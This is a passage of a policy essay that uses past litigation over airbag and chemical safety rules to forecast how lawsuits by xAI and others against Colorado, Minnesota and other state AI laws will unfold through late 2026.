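# What litigation against past safety rules predicts about AI regulatory fights

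## How safety rules are made and challenged in American courts

In the United States, a safety rule usually begins with a statute, and a government agency then works out the details. Courts can strike down the statute or the agency's work, so a company that dislikes a rule has a reason to sue. Makers of cars, cigarettes and chemicals have been suing for sixty years. Some of their suits ended a rule, while others delayed it for years or changed what the agency was willing to write next time. AI companies now sue too, mostly targeting the states, because Congress has passed little on AI and the states have passed a good deal. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, has sued California, Colorado and Minnesota.

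### One rule, from statute to ruling

Suppose household robots begin to injure people, and Congress passes a short statute that lets a federal agency set standards "reasonably necessary" to prevent such injuries. A manufacturer would learn almost nothing from the statute about how to build a robot, because Congress left the standards to the agency.

The agency opens a rulemaking, the process by which it proposes a binding rule, takes public comment and issues a final version. Its draft would require a robot to stop within half a second of touching a person, and the robot's box to carry the model's injury record. Along with the draft, the agency must explain where it gets the power to impose these requirements. Colorado's Department of Law did so in August 2026, when it proposed rules on AI and filed a *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026) with them.

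Anyone may then comment on the draft. Comment letters are meant partly to change the draft and partly to prepare for court, since judges often refuse to consider an objection that nobody raised at this stage. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, wrote to Colorado for its hearing on 26 October 2026. In that letter, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued that several provisions went beyond the statutory text, that the state had published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs, and that parts of the draft diverged needlessly from federal and other state frameworks. A lawyer could use the first two objections as claims in a lawsuit with very little change.

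The Colorado Attorney General's office has moved quickly on its rulemaking. It took informal comments until 13 July, filed its proposal on 11 August, and must adopt final rules before 1 January 2027, according to its page on the rulemaking.

In the robot example, the agency reads the letters, relaxes the limit from half a second to one second, and issues a final rule with a long explanation. The manufacturers' trade association sues within weeks, before the agency has fined anybody, in what lawyers call a pre-enforcement challenge. The association can challenge the rule on several grounds, which concern different points in the rule's history.

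A challenger can argue that the statute did not give the agency authority to issue the rule. It might argue, for example, that a power to prevent injuries does not include a power to make companies publish injury records. An agency that loses on this point cannot save the rule with better evidence. Under the major questions doctrine, the agency needs clear permission from Congress if the question has great economic or political weight.

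The association can also challenge the agency's reasoning, such as why it chose one second rather than two. Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, courts ask whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and gave a rational explanation, not whether one second is the best number. The test also protects people who want more regulation. In the airbag dispute of the 1980s, insurers used it to beat the government after an agency had dropped a rule.

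Requiring a company to print the injury record on the box is a compelled disclosure, which invites a free-speech claim because the First Amendment limits what the government may force a company to say. Here too, the quality of the agency's engineering data may not matter much.

Conflicts with federal law mostly arise when states set their own rules. If a federal rule gave robots one second to stop and a state required robots sold there to stop in a quarter of a second, manufacturers would argue preemption, the principle that federal law overrides state law, either because Congress expressly said so or because a company cannot obey both.

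If a challenge to a federal agency's rule succeeds, judges usually choose between remand, which sends the rule back for more work, and vacatur, which cancels it. A remanded rule can stay in force while the agency repairs its explanation, so manufacturers may still have to comply with it.

### When the rule is a state statute

If a state legislature wrote the one-second limit into a statute, much of the association's case would disappear. It could not argue that an agency exceeded its powers, because no agency would have acted. A legislature also does not have to compile a record, answer comments or explain why it picked a number. The association's remaining arguments would be that the statute violates the Constitution or is preempted by federal law.

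xAI's complaint against Colorado's first AI act, which required developers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, shows the change. PPC Land's report on the suit, *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations*, lists the grounds: free speech, due process, equal protection, and the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that stops states from unduly burdening trade across state lines. A complaint against a federal agency would normally have led with the evidence.

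A free-speech claim can make evidence matter again, though. When a law restricts speech because of its content, the state generally has to show that the restriction serves a compelling interest and goes no further than necessary. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to describe what they do as speech. xAI told the Colorado court that developing an AI model is an "expressive act", according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. If judges accept that description, they may examine state AI laws in general more closely.

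Challenging a whole statute before anyone has enforced it is also hard. In its brief opposing xAI's motion for a preliminary injunction, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court warned that bringing such a challenge "comes at a cost". The challenger has to show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its lawful ones, so it must consider every kind of company and product the law covers.

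Remedies differ too. A court that rules against a statute orders the responsible official, typically the state's attorney general, not to enforce it. The court cannot send the statute back to the legislature for better reasoning. The statute stays on the books, and the legislature can write a new one.

Colorado's legislature passed a statute and then told the attorney general to write rules under it, so a company could bring constitutional claims against the act and the kinds of claims used against agency rules against the attorney general's rules. Most binding American AI rules are simply state statutes. Past free-speech and preemption cases therefore apply to them fairly directly, while the history of chemical regulation, where the major fights were over an agency's evidence, applies only in part.

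### Preliminary injunctions

A lawsuit over a law can take years, so companies that want relief before the law takes effect ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that blocks enforcement while the case is decided. Judges weigh whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm (harm that money cannot later repair) in the meantime, how that harm compares with the harm to the other side, and where the public interest lies. A challenger that is likely to win can still be denied an injunction. In August 2025 the Supreme Court declined to restore an injunction against a Mississippi age-verification law even though Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought the challenger, the tech trade group NetChoice, was likely to succeed, as MLex reported in *US Supreme Court declines to reinstate block on Mississippi age-gating law* (2025).

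xAI's suit against Minnesota shows how much can turn on timing. Minnesota enacted a ban on AI "nudification" tools, which produce realistic nude images of real people, on 7 May 2026. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect, and two days later asked for an emergency order. Judge Donovan Frank refused. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), Frank wrote that a delay of nearly three months "suggests that harm is not immediate".

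On 4 September Frank also refused a preliminary injunction. Frank again relied on delay and the lack of irreparable harm, and found that the public interest favoured the state "steeply", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office in *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). AI Challenge Watch's case timeline, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, records that the judge never discussed whether xAI was likely to win.

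But on 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, granted xAI an injunction for the duration of its appeal, MPR News reported in *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), which relayed a local CBS report.

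That is hard to interpret. In February the same court upheld the denial of an injunction against Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes to a state legislator who had waited 16 months to ask for one (Bloomberg Law, *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*, 2026). The judges may have thought three months was a short enough wait, or they may have found the speech claim strong. The order's scope is also unclear. News reports describe the law as on hold, but xAI had asked the trial court only to bar enforcement against itself.

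Appeals courts can also revive a law that a lower court has blocked. A Texas judge blocked a state law on age checks in app stores, but the Fifth Circuit granted a stay, which paused the judge's order and let Texas enforce the law during the appeal. An early ruling in one of these cases is a poor guide to whether the law will be in force six months later.

### Who sues, and what they can win

Companies and their trade associations mostly sue to stop a law or cancel a rule, and rarely seek money. NetChoice has been the most persistent. An older count in LexisNexis' *NetChoice's Leadership of Tech's Legal Fights With States* lists ten NetChoice lawsuits against state laws, mainly on social media and children, with temporary injunctions in nine. AI developers are more used to being sued, but the law firm White & Case observed in *AI meets the gavel* that they now also bring constitutional challenges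 to new laws. xAI's suit over California's training-data law is one example.

The federal government usually defends rules, since it writes many of them, but on AI it has opposed the states' rules. Two weeks after xAI sued Colorado, the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side with its own argument. Colorado's act exempted AI tools that promote diversity or make up for past discrimination, and the department called this an unconstitutional double standard (LexisNexis, 2026). *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* reports that the department also filed in support of xAI in Minnesota in August (Constantin, 2026). The department can win the same injunction xAI wants.

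States sue companies too. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. If Florida won, a judge would in effect have written a safety rule that no legislature passed. In November 2026, four nonprofits went further and sued five AI companies to freeze frontier development altogether, as Nagle (2026) described in *Just the Docs*.

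People who have been injured can sue for damages. *State of the (Artificial) Union* (2026), by the law firm Alston & Bird, describes a suit by the family of a 14-year-old who became suicidal and died after an intense relationship with an AI companion. The family sued in 2024 and settled in January 2026, after the case had reached discovery, the stage at which a company must hand over internal documents. A settlement sets no legal precedent, but its cost gives other companies a reason to change their products.

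Insurers pay for other people's accidents, so they sometimes want stricter rules than the manufacturers do. In AI cases, they have sued over harm to themselves. Alston & Bird mention an insurer that sued a chatbot developer after the chatbot allegedly drafted 44 filings to reopen a case the insurer had settled.

### The main AI rules in December 2026

California's SB 53 was the model for the frontier laws in the table. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The state laws set the threshold at models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties.

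| Rule | Date | Subject | Suit pending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | None known |
| California automated-decision regulations | Duties start 1 January 2027 | Notice, and an opt-out or human appeal, when software makes significant decisions about people | None known |
| New York RAISE Act | 19 March 2026, according to Alston & Bird | Similar to SB 53, with incident reports due in 72 hours | None known |
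| Illinois SB 315 | Signed by early August 2026 | Similar, plus independent audits | None known |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Due to start 1 January 2027 | Notice, explanation and human review when software influences decisions on jobs, loans or housing | Yes: xAI and the Justice Department, on hold |
| Minnesota HF 1606 | In force 1 August 2026, halted 2 October | Ban on nudification tools | Yes: xAI, on appeal |
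| Federal executive order | December 2025 | Task force to challenge state AI laws | None known |
| Federal executive order | June 2026 | Voluntary sharing of models with the government before release | None known |

Some of these entries are uncertain. The New York date may come from the act's original text, and later amendments could have moved it. The Illinois bill was still awaiting the governor's signature in June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the governor had signed it by 3 August, according to *Congress needs an AI framework now* (Knapp, 2026). Knapp also reports that two House members had introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of a draft that would have overridden some state laws for three years. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that California has added another act this year, SB 813, which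 began as a proposal for the state to designate private bodies that certify AI models.

Colorado's 2024 AI act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. xAI sued in April, and before any judge had considered the merits, the state agreed not to enforce the act until the court ruled on an injunction. Bloomberg Government reported in *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) that violations up to 14 days after that ruling would carry no penalty. The legislature then replaced the act with the narrower SB 26-189. The agreement also covers a replacement law, according to the terms quoted in the law firm Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation*. xAI must file its injunction motion within 28 days after the state adopts final rules. If Colorado adopts them by its own deadline, the motion is due by late January 2027.

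The privacy group EPIC notes in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the new act drops many of the provisions xAI attacked, so there may be little left to fight about. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) was still telling companies in *A view from DC* to treat 1 January as the start date.

The federal orders bind federal agencies but cannot cancel state statutes by themselves, so the administration has to persuade a court or Congress. In the December order, President Trump also told the Commerce Department to list objectionable state laws and the Federal Trade Commission to issue a policy statement. Both the list and the statement were overdue in June, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

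### What past cases can predict

Predicting from old lawsuits requires stating a pattern and the conditions under which it held. One possible pattern is that if a company sues well before a state law's start date, and the state would rather wait than fight, the law will start late and in a weaker form. Colorado fits this pattern, but a state working group had already proposed a much narrower law on 17 March 2026, three weeks before xAI sued, so the weakening may have been coming anyway. Colorado is therefore only weak evidence for the pattern.

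Past disputes are better evidence than the AI suits, but only somewhat. The record consists of a handful of disputes that are famous partly because something dramatic happened in them, while rules that companies accepted without a fight are less well documented. Most of the AI suits are too recent to test anything, and no judge has yet ruled on whether the Colorado or Minnesota law is valid. A forecast based on past disputes can still be checked if it states the condition under which it applies. A case counts against the historical pattern only if that condition holds and the outcome differs; if the condition never arises, the forecast remains untested.

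## Delay: why airbags took 29 years to become mandatory

In July 1969 the US Department of Transportation proposed a new kind of safety standard, which would require cars to protect occupants who did nothing to protect themselves. Manufacturers already had to install seat belts, but most people left them unbuckled. Two devices could do this. The airbag inflates out of the steering wheel or dashboard when a sensor detects a crash, and the automatic belt hangs from the door and wraps around the occupant as the door closes. Officials called both passive restraints. Front airbags became mandatory in all new cars and light trucks in September 1998, 29 years after the proposal.

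Car makers opposed the airbag for most of those 29 years and sued over the rule, but they won very little in court. The most important lawsuit came from insurance companies that wanted to keep the rule. In that case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co.* (1983), Justice Byron White counted about 60 rulemaking notices on the subject. By then, officials had adopted and dropped the requirement twice.

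### The test dummy and the car that would not start

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 requires the agency now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to set standards that are practicable, meet the need for safety and are "stated in objective terms". The last requirement caused the most trouble for the airbag.

NHTSA adopted its first passive restraint requirement in November 1970, to take effect in 1973. In a taped Oval Office meeting on 27 April 1971, Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca, the chairman and president of Ford, complained to President Nixon about the cost of safety rules. The White House then pressured the Department of Transportation. By early 1972 officials had postponed full passive protection to cars built after 15 August 1975. For the two years before that date, manufacturers could instead fit ordinary belts with an ignition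 interlock, which kept the car from starting until the people in front had buckled up.

Chrysler, Ford, American Motors and others had meanwhile challenged the standard in the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. They argued mainly that the 1966 act allowed only standards that existing products could meet, and that airbags were not ready. The court rejected this argument in *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* in December 1972. It held that Congress had wanted safer cars than the industry was then building, so NHTSA could require manufacturers to develop something new. It also found that the agency had enough evidence for its choice. The ruling was an important win for technology-forcing rules, which require more safety than the industry's current products provide.

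The manufacturers did win one point. NHTSA measured compliance by crashing cars with dummies inside, but it specified the dummy's neck, chest and head so loosely that two careful laboratories could get different results from the same car. The court held that a standard that depended on such a dummy was not "objective". It told the agency to specify a better dummy and then give manufacturers reasonable time to use it. NHTSA published the new specification in August 1973, eight months after the ruling.

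Public anger at the interlock set the airbag back more than the court rulings had. Most manufacturers chose the interlock for their 1974 models, and a bag of groceries on the passenger seat could keep a car from starting. In October 1974 Congress barred NHTSA from requiring interlocks or even accepting them as a way to comply. It also required NHTSA to submit any standard that a system other than seat belts could satisfy, and gave the two houses the power to veto it. The complaints were not about airbags, since almost nobody owned one, but any airbag rule now had to get past Congress as well as the courts.

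### Coleman, Adams and the Carter rule

The department pushed the 1975 date back a year. In June 1976 Transportation Secretary William Coleman reopened the question and held hearings. In December he announced that he was suspending the requirement, even though he had concluded that passive restraints were technologically and economically feasible. He did so in effect because of the backlash against the ignition interlock. He expected widespread public resistance to passive restraints too, and proposed to win people over first with a demonstration project that would put them in up to 500,000 cars.

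The Carter administration took office a few weeks later. Coleman's successor, Brock Adams, thought the demonstration unnecessary and issued a new mandatory rule in mid-1977. It required passive restraints in large cars from the 1982 model year and in all cars from the 1984 model year, and it let each manufacturer choose between airbags and automatic belts. The choice seemed harmless in 1977 because NHTSA assumed that 60% of new cars would have airbags.

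The Pacific Legal Foundation, a conservative public-interest law firm, sued over the Adams rule. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the rule in 1979, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Congress did not use its veto. The lawsuit did not delay the rule, since it ended about two years before the first deadline.

Ten years after the first proposal, judges had upheld the core of the mandate in two cases, and manufacturers were preparing to comply.

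### The rescission and the insurers' lawsuit

Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981. In February the new transportation secretary, Andrew Lewis, reopened the rulemaking because of the car industry's financial difficulties. In April NHTSA delayed the requirement for large cars by a year and proposed dropping it altogether, which it did in October.

NHTSA's argument had merit. By 1981 manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, most of them easy to detach. Once detached, an automatic belt works like an ordinary one, which the owner has to choose to buckle. Manufacturers would have spent about $1 billion on equipment that might barely raise belt use, and NHTSA feared the public would come to see safety rules in general as a waste of money.

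This argument is odd because manufacturers had created the problem. They had picked the least useful way to comply, and the agency then cited their choice as a reason to drop the rule.

State Farm, the car insurer, and the National Association of Independent Insurers challenged the rescission and won in the D.C. Circuit in 1982. The manufacturers and the government took the case to the Supreme Court, where the manufacturers' association argued that judges should review a decision to drop a rule as leniently as a decision not to make one. Justice White, writing for the Court, rejected that argument. An agency that revokes a standard is changing a settled policy, so it must give a reasoned analysis for the change, beyond what it would need if it had never acted.

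All nine justices agreed that NHTSA's rescission was arbitrary because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. Even if NHTSA was right that detachable belts would do little good, it could have required airbags, which work without being buckled, or belts that do not detach. The justices divided five to four on whether NHTSA had also dismissed the belts too quickly. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the four, thought that a new president's administration could legitimately weigh the costs and benefits differently.

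State Farm is now the standard authority for arbitrary-and-capricious review, but the justices only sent the matter back to NHTSA for more work and did not put the Adams rule into force. The D.C. Circuit had gone further in August 1982, setting a new compliance date of September 1983 and asking whether manufacturers could meet it. NHTSA replied that, based on what manufacturers had told it, they could not comply before September 1985. Because companies had stopped preparing, an unlawful decision could still delay compliance by about three years.

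### Dole's escape clause and the 1991 statute

Elizabeth Dole, the next transportation secretary, issued the replacement rule in July 1984. Manufacturers had to put passive restraints in 10% of their cars for the 1987 model year, 25% for 1988, 40% for 1989 and all of them from September 1989. During the phase-in, a car with an airbag counted as one and a half cars, which rewarded companies for going beyond belts. Manufacturers could still choose which device to fit, and that choice later mattered in *Geier v. American Honda*, a Supreme Court case about whether federal law overrode state damages claims.

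Dole also included a clause that would end the passive restraint requirement if, by April 1989, states with two-thirds of the US population had passed laws requiring people to wear seat belts. Car makers paid for a campaign for such laws. New York enacted the first in July 1984, and many states followed. But a state counted only if its law met certain criteria, such as a minimum fine, and many of the new laws did not. Insurers sued again over the clause, and in 1986 the D.C. Circuit held that it was too early to decide, since nobody knew whether the clause would take effect. States with qualifying laws did not reach two-thirds of the population in time, so the requirement stood.

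To avoid airbags, the industry campaigned for seat belt laws that America might not otherwise have had for years. Those laws saved a great many people, and the campaign probably did more for safety than anything else the industry did to resist airbags.

Even the Dole rule did not require airbags, and many cars from around 1990 have motorised belts instead. The market then shifted toward airbags. In 1988 Chrysler announced that it would make driver airbags standard in its American-built cars. Its chairman, Lee Iacocca, who had complained to Nixon in 1971, now promoted airbags in advertisements. In December 1991 Congress passed the Intermodal Surface Transportation Efficiency Act, mainly a highway funding law, which directed NHTSA to require front airbags on both sides. The requirement covered all new cars from September 1997 and all light trucks from September 1998.

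### Dividing up the 29 years

The table lists the main cause of delay in each period. These choices are judgments, and several periods had more than one cause.

| Stretch | Length | What happened | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1969 to November 1970 | 1 year 4 months | NHTSA wrote the first rule | Agency |
| November 1970 to December 1972 | 2 years 1 month | Start moved from 1973 to 1975 after Ford's appeal to Nixon; manufacturers' suit pending | Industry, through the White House |
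| December 1972 to August 1973 | 8 months | NHTSA replaced the test dummy | Court |
| August 1973 to June 1976 | 2 years 10 months | Interlock, public anger, 1974 statute, another year's postponement | Congress and agency |
| June 1976 to July 1977 | 1 year 1 month | Coleman suspended the rule; Adams restored it | Transportation secretaries |
| July 1977 to February 1981 | 3 years 7 months | Notice period under the Adams rule | Agency |
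| February 1981 to June 1983 | 2 years 4 months | Rescission, until the insurers won | White House |
| June 1983 to July 1984 | 1 year 1 month | Dole wrote a new rule | Agency |
| July 1984 to September 1989 | 5 years 2 months | Phase-in and escape clause | Agency |
| September 1989 to December 1991 | 2 years 3 months | Rule in force, but belts satisfied it | Industry's choice under the rule |
| December 1991 to September 1998 | 6 years 9 months | Notice period in the statute | Congress |

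Only the eight months that NHTSA spent on the crash-test dummy, about 2% of the 29 years, followed directly from a company's victory in court. Blaming the manufacturers' suit for the whole two years before the ruling as well would raise the share to a little under 10%, but that is too harsh.

The largest part of the delay was the notice that officials and legislators gave manufacturers before a rule was due to take effect, which added up to 15 and a half of the 29 years. Some of this notice was reasonable, because a company needs several years to redesign a car. But the last and longest notice period began when manufacturers were already fitting airbags by choice.

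The notice period under Adams achieved nothing only because the Reagan administration then cancelled the rule, so the table could perhaps attribute those 3 years and 7 months to the White House as well. That would bring the White House's share of the later delay to nearly six years. The last column also understates the industry's role. Ford appealed to Nixon, the 1981 rescission was a response to the industry's financial trouble, and car makers financed the belt-law campaign. The companies caused a lot of the delay, but mostly by lobbying.

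Judges mostly sided with the mandate in the airbag dispute, but the case for blaming lawsuits is stronger when one looks beyond airbags. In *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, Mashaw and Harfst argue that "devastating losses" in pre-enforcement challenges helped push NHTSA away from writing rules and towards recalling defective cars by the mid-1980s. An agency that expects to lose in court may also write softer rules or give longer notice, which a table of court dates would not show. Mashaw and Harfst also blame Congress and the White House, and they call the slow period that followed "massively over-determined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it.

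The insurers' suit probably shortened the 29-year delay. Without it, the 1981 rescission would have stood, and NHTSA would have had no legal duty to reconsider it.

### What the delay cost

In 1977 NHTSA estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year. In 1980 it estimated that they could prevent 9,000 deaths a year. NHTSA assumed in both estimates that every car on the road had them.

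Later estimates of lives saved are much lower than the early forecasts. NHTSA estimated that front airbags saved about 2,800 lives in 2017, when nearly all cars had them. Most of the gap comes from increased seat belt use, which rose from little more than one in ten American drivers around 1980 to about nine in ten in 2017, leaving fewer deaths for airbags to prevent. The early forecasts also covered automatic belts and overestimated how well an airbag protects someone who wears no belt.

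Delaying a safety rule by six years makes each year's savings arrive six years late, so the total loss of life equals six years of savings at the full annual rate. The Adams rule would have covered all cars from the 1984 model year, and the Dole rule covered them from the 1990 model year, six years later. If the full rate is 9,000 lives a year, the delay led to 54,000 deaths. If it is 2,800 a year, the delay led to about 17,000.

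Neither number is right, because manufacturers were not planning to install airbags. If they had put detachable belts in 99% of cars, as they intended in 1981, and most owners had detached them, the Adams rule might have saved few people. The second figure is a decent guess at what was lost if NHTSA would otherwise have answered the industry's plans with an airbags-only rule. It may be low, since an airbag would have helped more people in the 1980s, when few wore belts. Mashaw and Harfst say only that deferring to the industry's timetable "may well have cost lives", and the evidence supports little more than that.

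Early airbags also killed people, more than 290 of them in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008 by NHTSA's count. Most of the victims were not wearing belts properly, and many were small children in the front seat. Part of the cause was NHTSA's test, which required manufacturers to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a 30-mile-an-hour crash, so they built bags that inflated very hard. In 1997 the agency let them use weaker ones.

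These deaths are a weak argument for the delay, because the long wait did little to make the technology ready. General Motors sold about 10,000 cars with airbags in the mid-1970s and then stopped, so engineers had few real-world crashes to learn from. Coleman's demonstration project, with up to half a million cars, might have exposed the danger to children before airbags were in tens of millions of vehicles. His plan was arguably better than either the rule that replaced it or the rescission that followed.

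The delay also hurt suppliers. Eaton, an industrial manufacturer that developed one of the first airbag systems for cars in the late 1960s, left the business before any mandate took effect. When officials cancel a rule, suppliers that invested because of it lose their money, and fewer suppliers are ready for the next rule.

### Colorado: officials who already wanted a different law

How AI laws fare therefore depends partly on the officials who have to defend them. Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI act in May 2024 "with reservations", according to Bloomberg Law's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024), and asked industry and others to use the time before it took effect to "fine tune the provisions".

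The act was due to start on 1 February 2026. Legislators tried to amend it in 2025 but could not agree on how. At a special session that August, a deal collapsed within half a day of its announcement, according to the Miami Herald's *After two years of struggle, lawmakers are poised to rewrite* (2026), so they moved the start to 30 June 2026 instead. Attorney General Phil Weiser, whose job was to enforce the act and defend it in court, called the act "really problematic" in August 2025. xAI (2026) later quoted the remark in its complaint.

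Polis then convened a working group of technology companies and consumer advocates. In March 2026 the group unanimously agreed on a draft that would have replaced most of the act with a set of notices and moved the start date to 1 January 2027, according to Law and the Workplace's *Colorado Takes a Major Step Towards Rewriting Its AI Law* (2026).

xAI sued on 9 April, 82 days before the act was due to start. No legislator had yet introduced the working group's draft as a bill, and the session would end in mid-May, so the old act could still have come into force.

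The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against the Colorado AI Act on 24 April, four months after the president's executive order against state AI laws. It was the department's first move in court against such a law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 entitles the federal government to join any equal-protection case that the attorney general certifies as important to the general public, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico let it in the same day. The department objected to the Colorado act's exemption for diversity programmes. It also argued that the act forced companies to discriminate, because a developer who could be liable whenever a system's results differed between groups would adjust the system by race or sex to even them out. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* sets out both arguments.

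Also on 24 April, all sides asked the court to suspend the case. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed on 27 April, in an order that the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* reproduces in full. The order protects every company, not only xAI, and rules out investigations as well as penalties.

Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May. Only eight of them voted against it, all Republicans, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

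Most of the preventive duties in Colorado's 2024 AI act are gone. Developers no longer have to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, and companies no longer have to run risk-management programmes or assess a system's impact before they use it. Legislators also dropped the diversity exemption. The remaining duties mostly require companies to inform the people affected. A company must tell people when software will materially influence a decision about them, such as one on a job or a loan. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain it and the software's part in it. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human to review the decision, where that is commercially reasonable. Developers must document a system's uses and known limits for their business customers. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, usually after giving the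 company 60 days to fix the problem, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains.

The suit seems to have had very little effect on the content of the law. Woodruff (2026), in *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says*, reported that the bill was "virtually identical" to the March draft with one exception, which made it stricter. Legislators cut the period in which a company can fix a violation from 90 days to 60 and added an expiry date in 2030. The working group had therefore settled the ways in which the law was weakened before xAI filed, and the new start date was also in the March draft.

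The bill's main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, blamed the Trump administration's policy and technology companies' spending on lobbying. A company's private threat to sue could also have influenced the working group, but no published draft would show it.

The suit may have helped the bill pass. The bill's sponsors said that repealing the old act would make xAI's case moot, according to Axios' *Colorado lawmakers introduce new AI rules* (2026), and Davis Wright Tremaine lists the litigation among the reasons for the rewrite. But the working group's members, from the state chamber of commerce to consumer groups, were already pressing legislators to pass their compromise unchanged. The bill would probably have passed anyway, though perhaps more slowly. If it had failed, the agreement would have kept Weiser from enforcing the original act.

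The suit clearly adds delay after 1 January 2027. The new act will take effect that day, but Weiser's office cannot punish anyone under it until two weeks after a ruling on a motion that xAI has not yet filed. As of mid-November, the only activity in the case since April was a lawyer's withdrawal. Davis Wright Tremaine told clients in May that the motion was due by 11 June, but that date passed without one. The order ties the deadline to the state's final rules, which were still an interim draft in late October.

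Business groups also wanted more time. In the Chamber of Commerce's letter, Crenshaw asked that companies get at least twelve months to comply after the rules became final. The state had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Under the April order, companies may get several months free of penalties anyway, and xAI has no strong reason to hurry.

The state's position may also change, because Polis and Weiser both reach their term limits in January 2027. Their successors will decide whether to defend the new act, renegotiate the truce or ask legislators for another rewrite. In the airbag dispute, new transportation secretaries reversed their predecessors' decisions in 1977 and 1981.

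### Minnesota: a state that fought

According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, legislators passed the state's ban on AI "nudification" tools by 197 votes to 1, and Attorney General Keith Ellison defended it from the start.

Timing hurt xAI in Minnesota, where the court denied both its emergency motion and its request for a preliminary injunction. In denying the emergency motion, Judge Donovan Frank cited an earlier challenge to the state's election deepfake law, in which another judge had held that the plaintiffs could have sued on the day the law was enacted. On that view, courts measure a company's delay from the day the governor signs a law, not the day it takes effect.

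By the same measure, xAI waited much longer in Colorado, where it sued almost 23 months after Polis signed the act. No judge had to consider whether that delay counted against xAI, because Weiser agreed to stop enforcement first. In Minnesota, Frank told the two sides to try to agree on a standstill, but they could not.

xAI had also changed its chatbot Grok in Minnesota after the ban took effect, and according to eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* the judge took that into account when considering whether the company needed urgent relief. This puts a company in an awkward position. If it complies while it sues, it weakens its claim that it needs a court's help at once, and if it does not comply it risks penalties of up to $500,000 for each violation.

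On 2 October, two months after the ban became enforceable, the Eighth Circuit halted enforcement for the length of the appeal. A company had won a delay in court against officials who wanted to enforce their law. Car makers managed that only once, in the dispute over the test dummy. This delay could last longer than the eight months they won, because a federal appeal often takes about a year. It could also end quickly, since the judges have not ruled on whether the ban is valid. Ellison's motion to dismiss the case in Frank's court is on hold during the appeal.

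Colorado and Minnesota together suggest that suing early matters less than how committed the government is to its law. If the government has doubts, a company can get a delay by agreement, without proving anything. If the government is determined to enforce the law, the company needs a court order, and its first request may fail because it waited to sue.

If a company sues over a state AI law before the law takes effect, and the governor or attorney general has already publicly asked legislators to weaken or postpone it, there is about an 80% chance that the state will delay enforcement before any judge rules on the law's validity. The delay could come by agreement or by a new statute. Colorado does not count as a success for this forecast because its case helped suggest it. A state that met these conditions but enforced the law on its original date, or gave way only after losing in court,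 would count against the forecast.

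## Proof: how chemical lawsuits raised the evidence a regulator needs

Regulators can't test a workplace limit for a cancer-causing gas the way engineers test an airbag by crashing a car, because the cancer may take 20 years to appear and regulators can't expose people on purpose. They have to estimate the danger at low doses from deaths at high doses and from animal experiments. In four lawsuits between 1975 and 1991, chemical companies asked American courts how much of this estimation the law allowed. Regulators won the first two and lost the last two.

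### Vinyl chloride: a rule that cost a quarter of the forecast

Manufacturers make PVC plastic from a gas called vinyl chloride. In January 1974 the tyre and chemical company B. F. Goodrich told the government that three workers from its PVC plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma of the liver, a cancer that normally affected no more than 30 people a year. Companies eventually reported 13 deaths.

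The legal limit for vinyl chloride in workplace air was then 500 parts per million (ppm). The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, cut it to 50 ppm in April as an emergency measure. Days later, a laboratory working for the industry's trade association found the same cancer in mice exposed to 50 ppm. In October OSHA set a permanent limit of 1 ppm, close to the lowest level instruments could detect.

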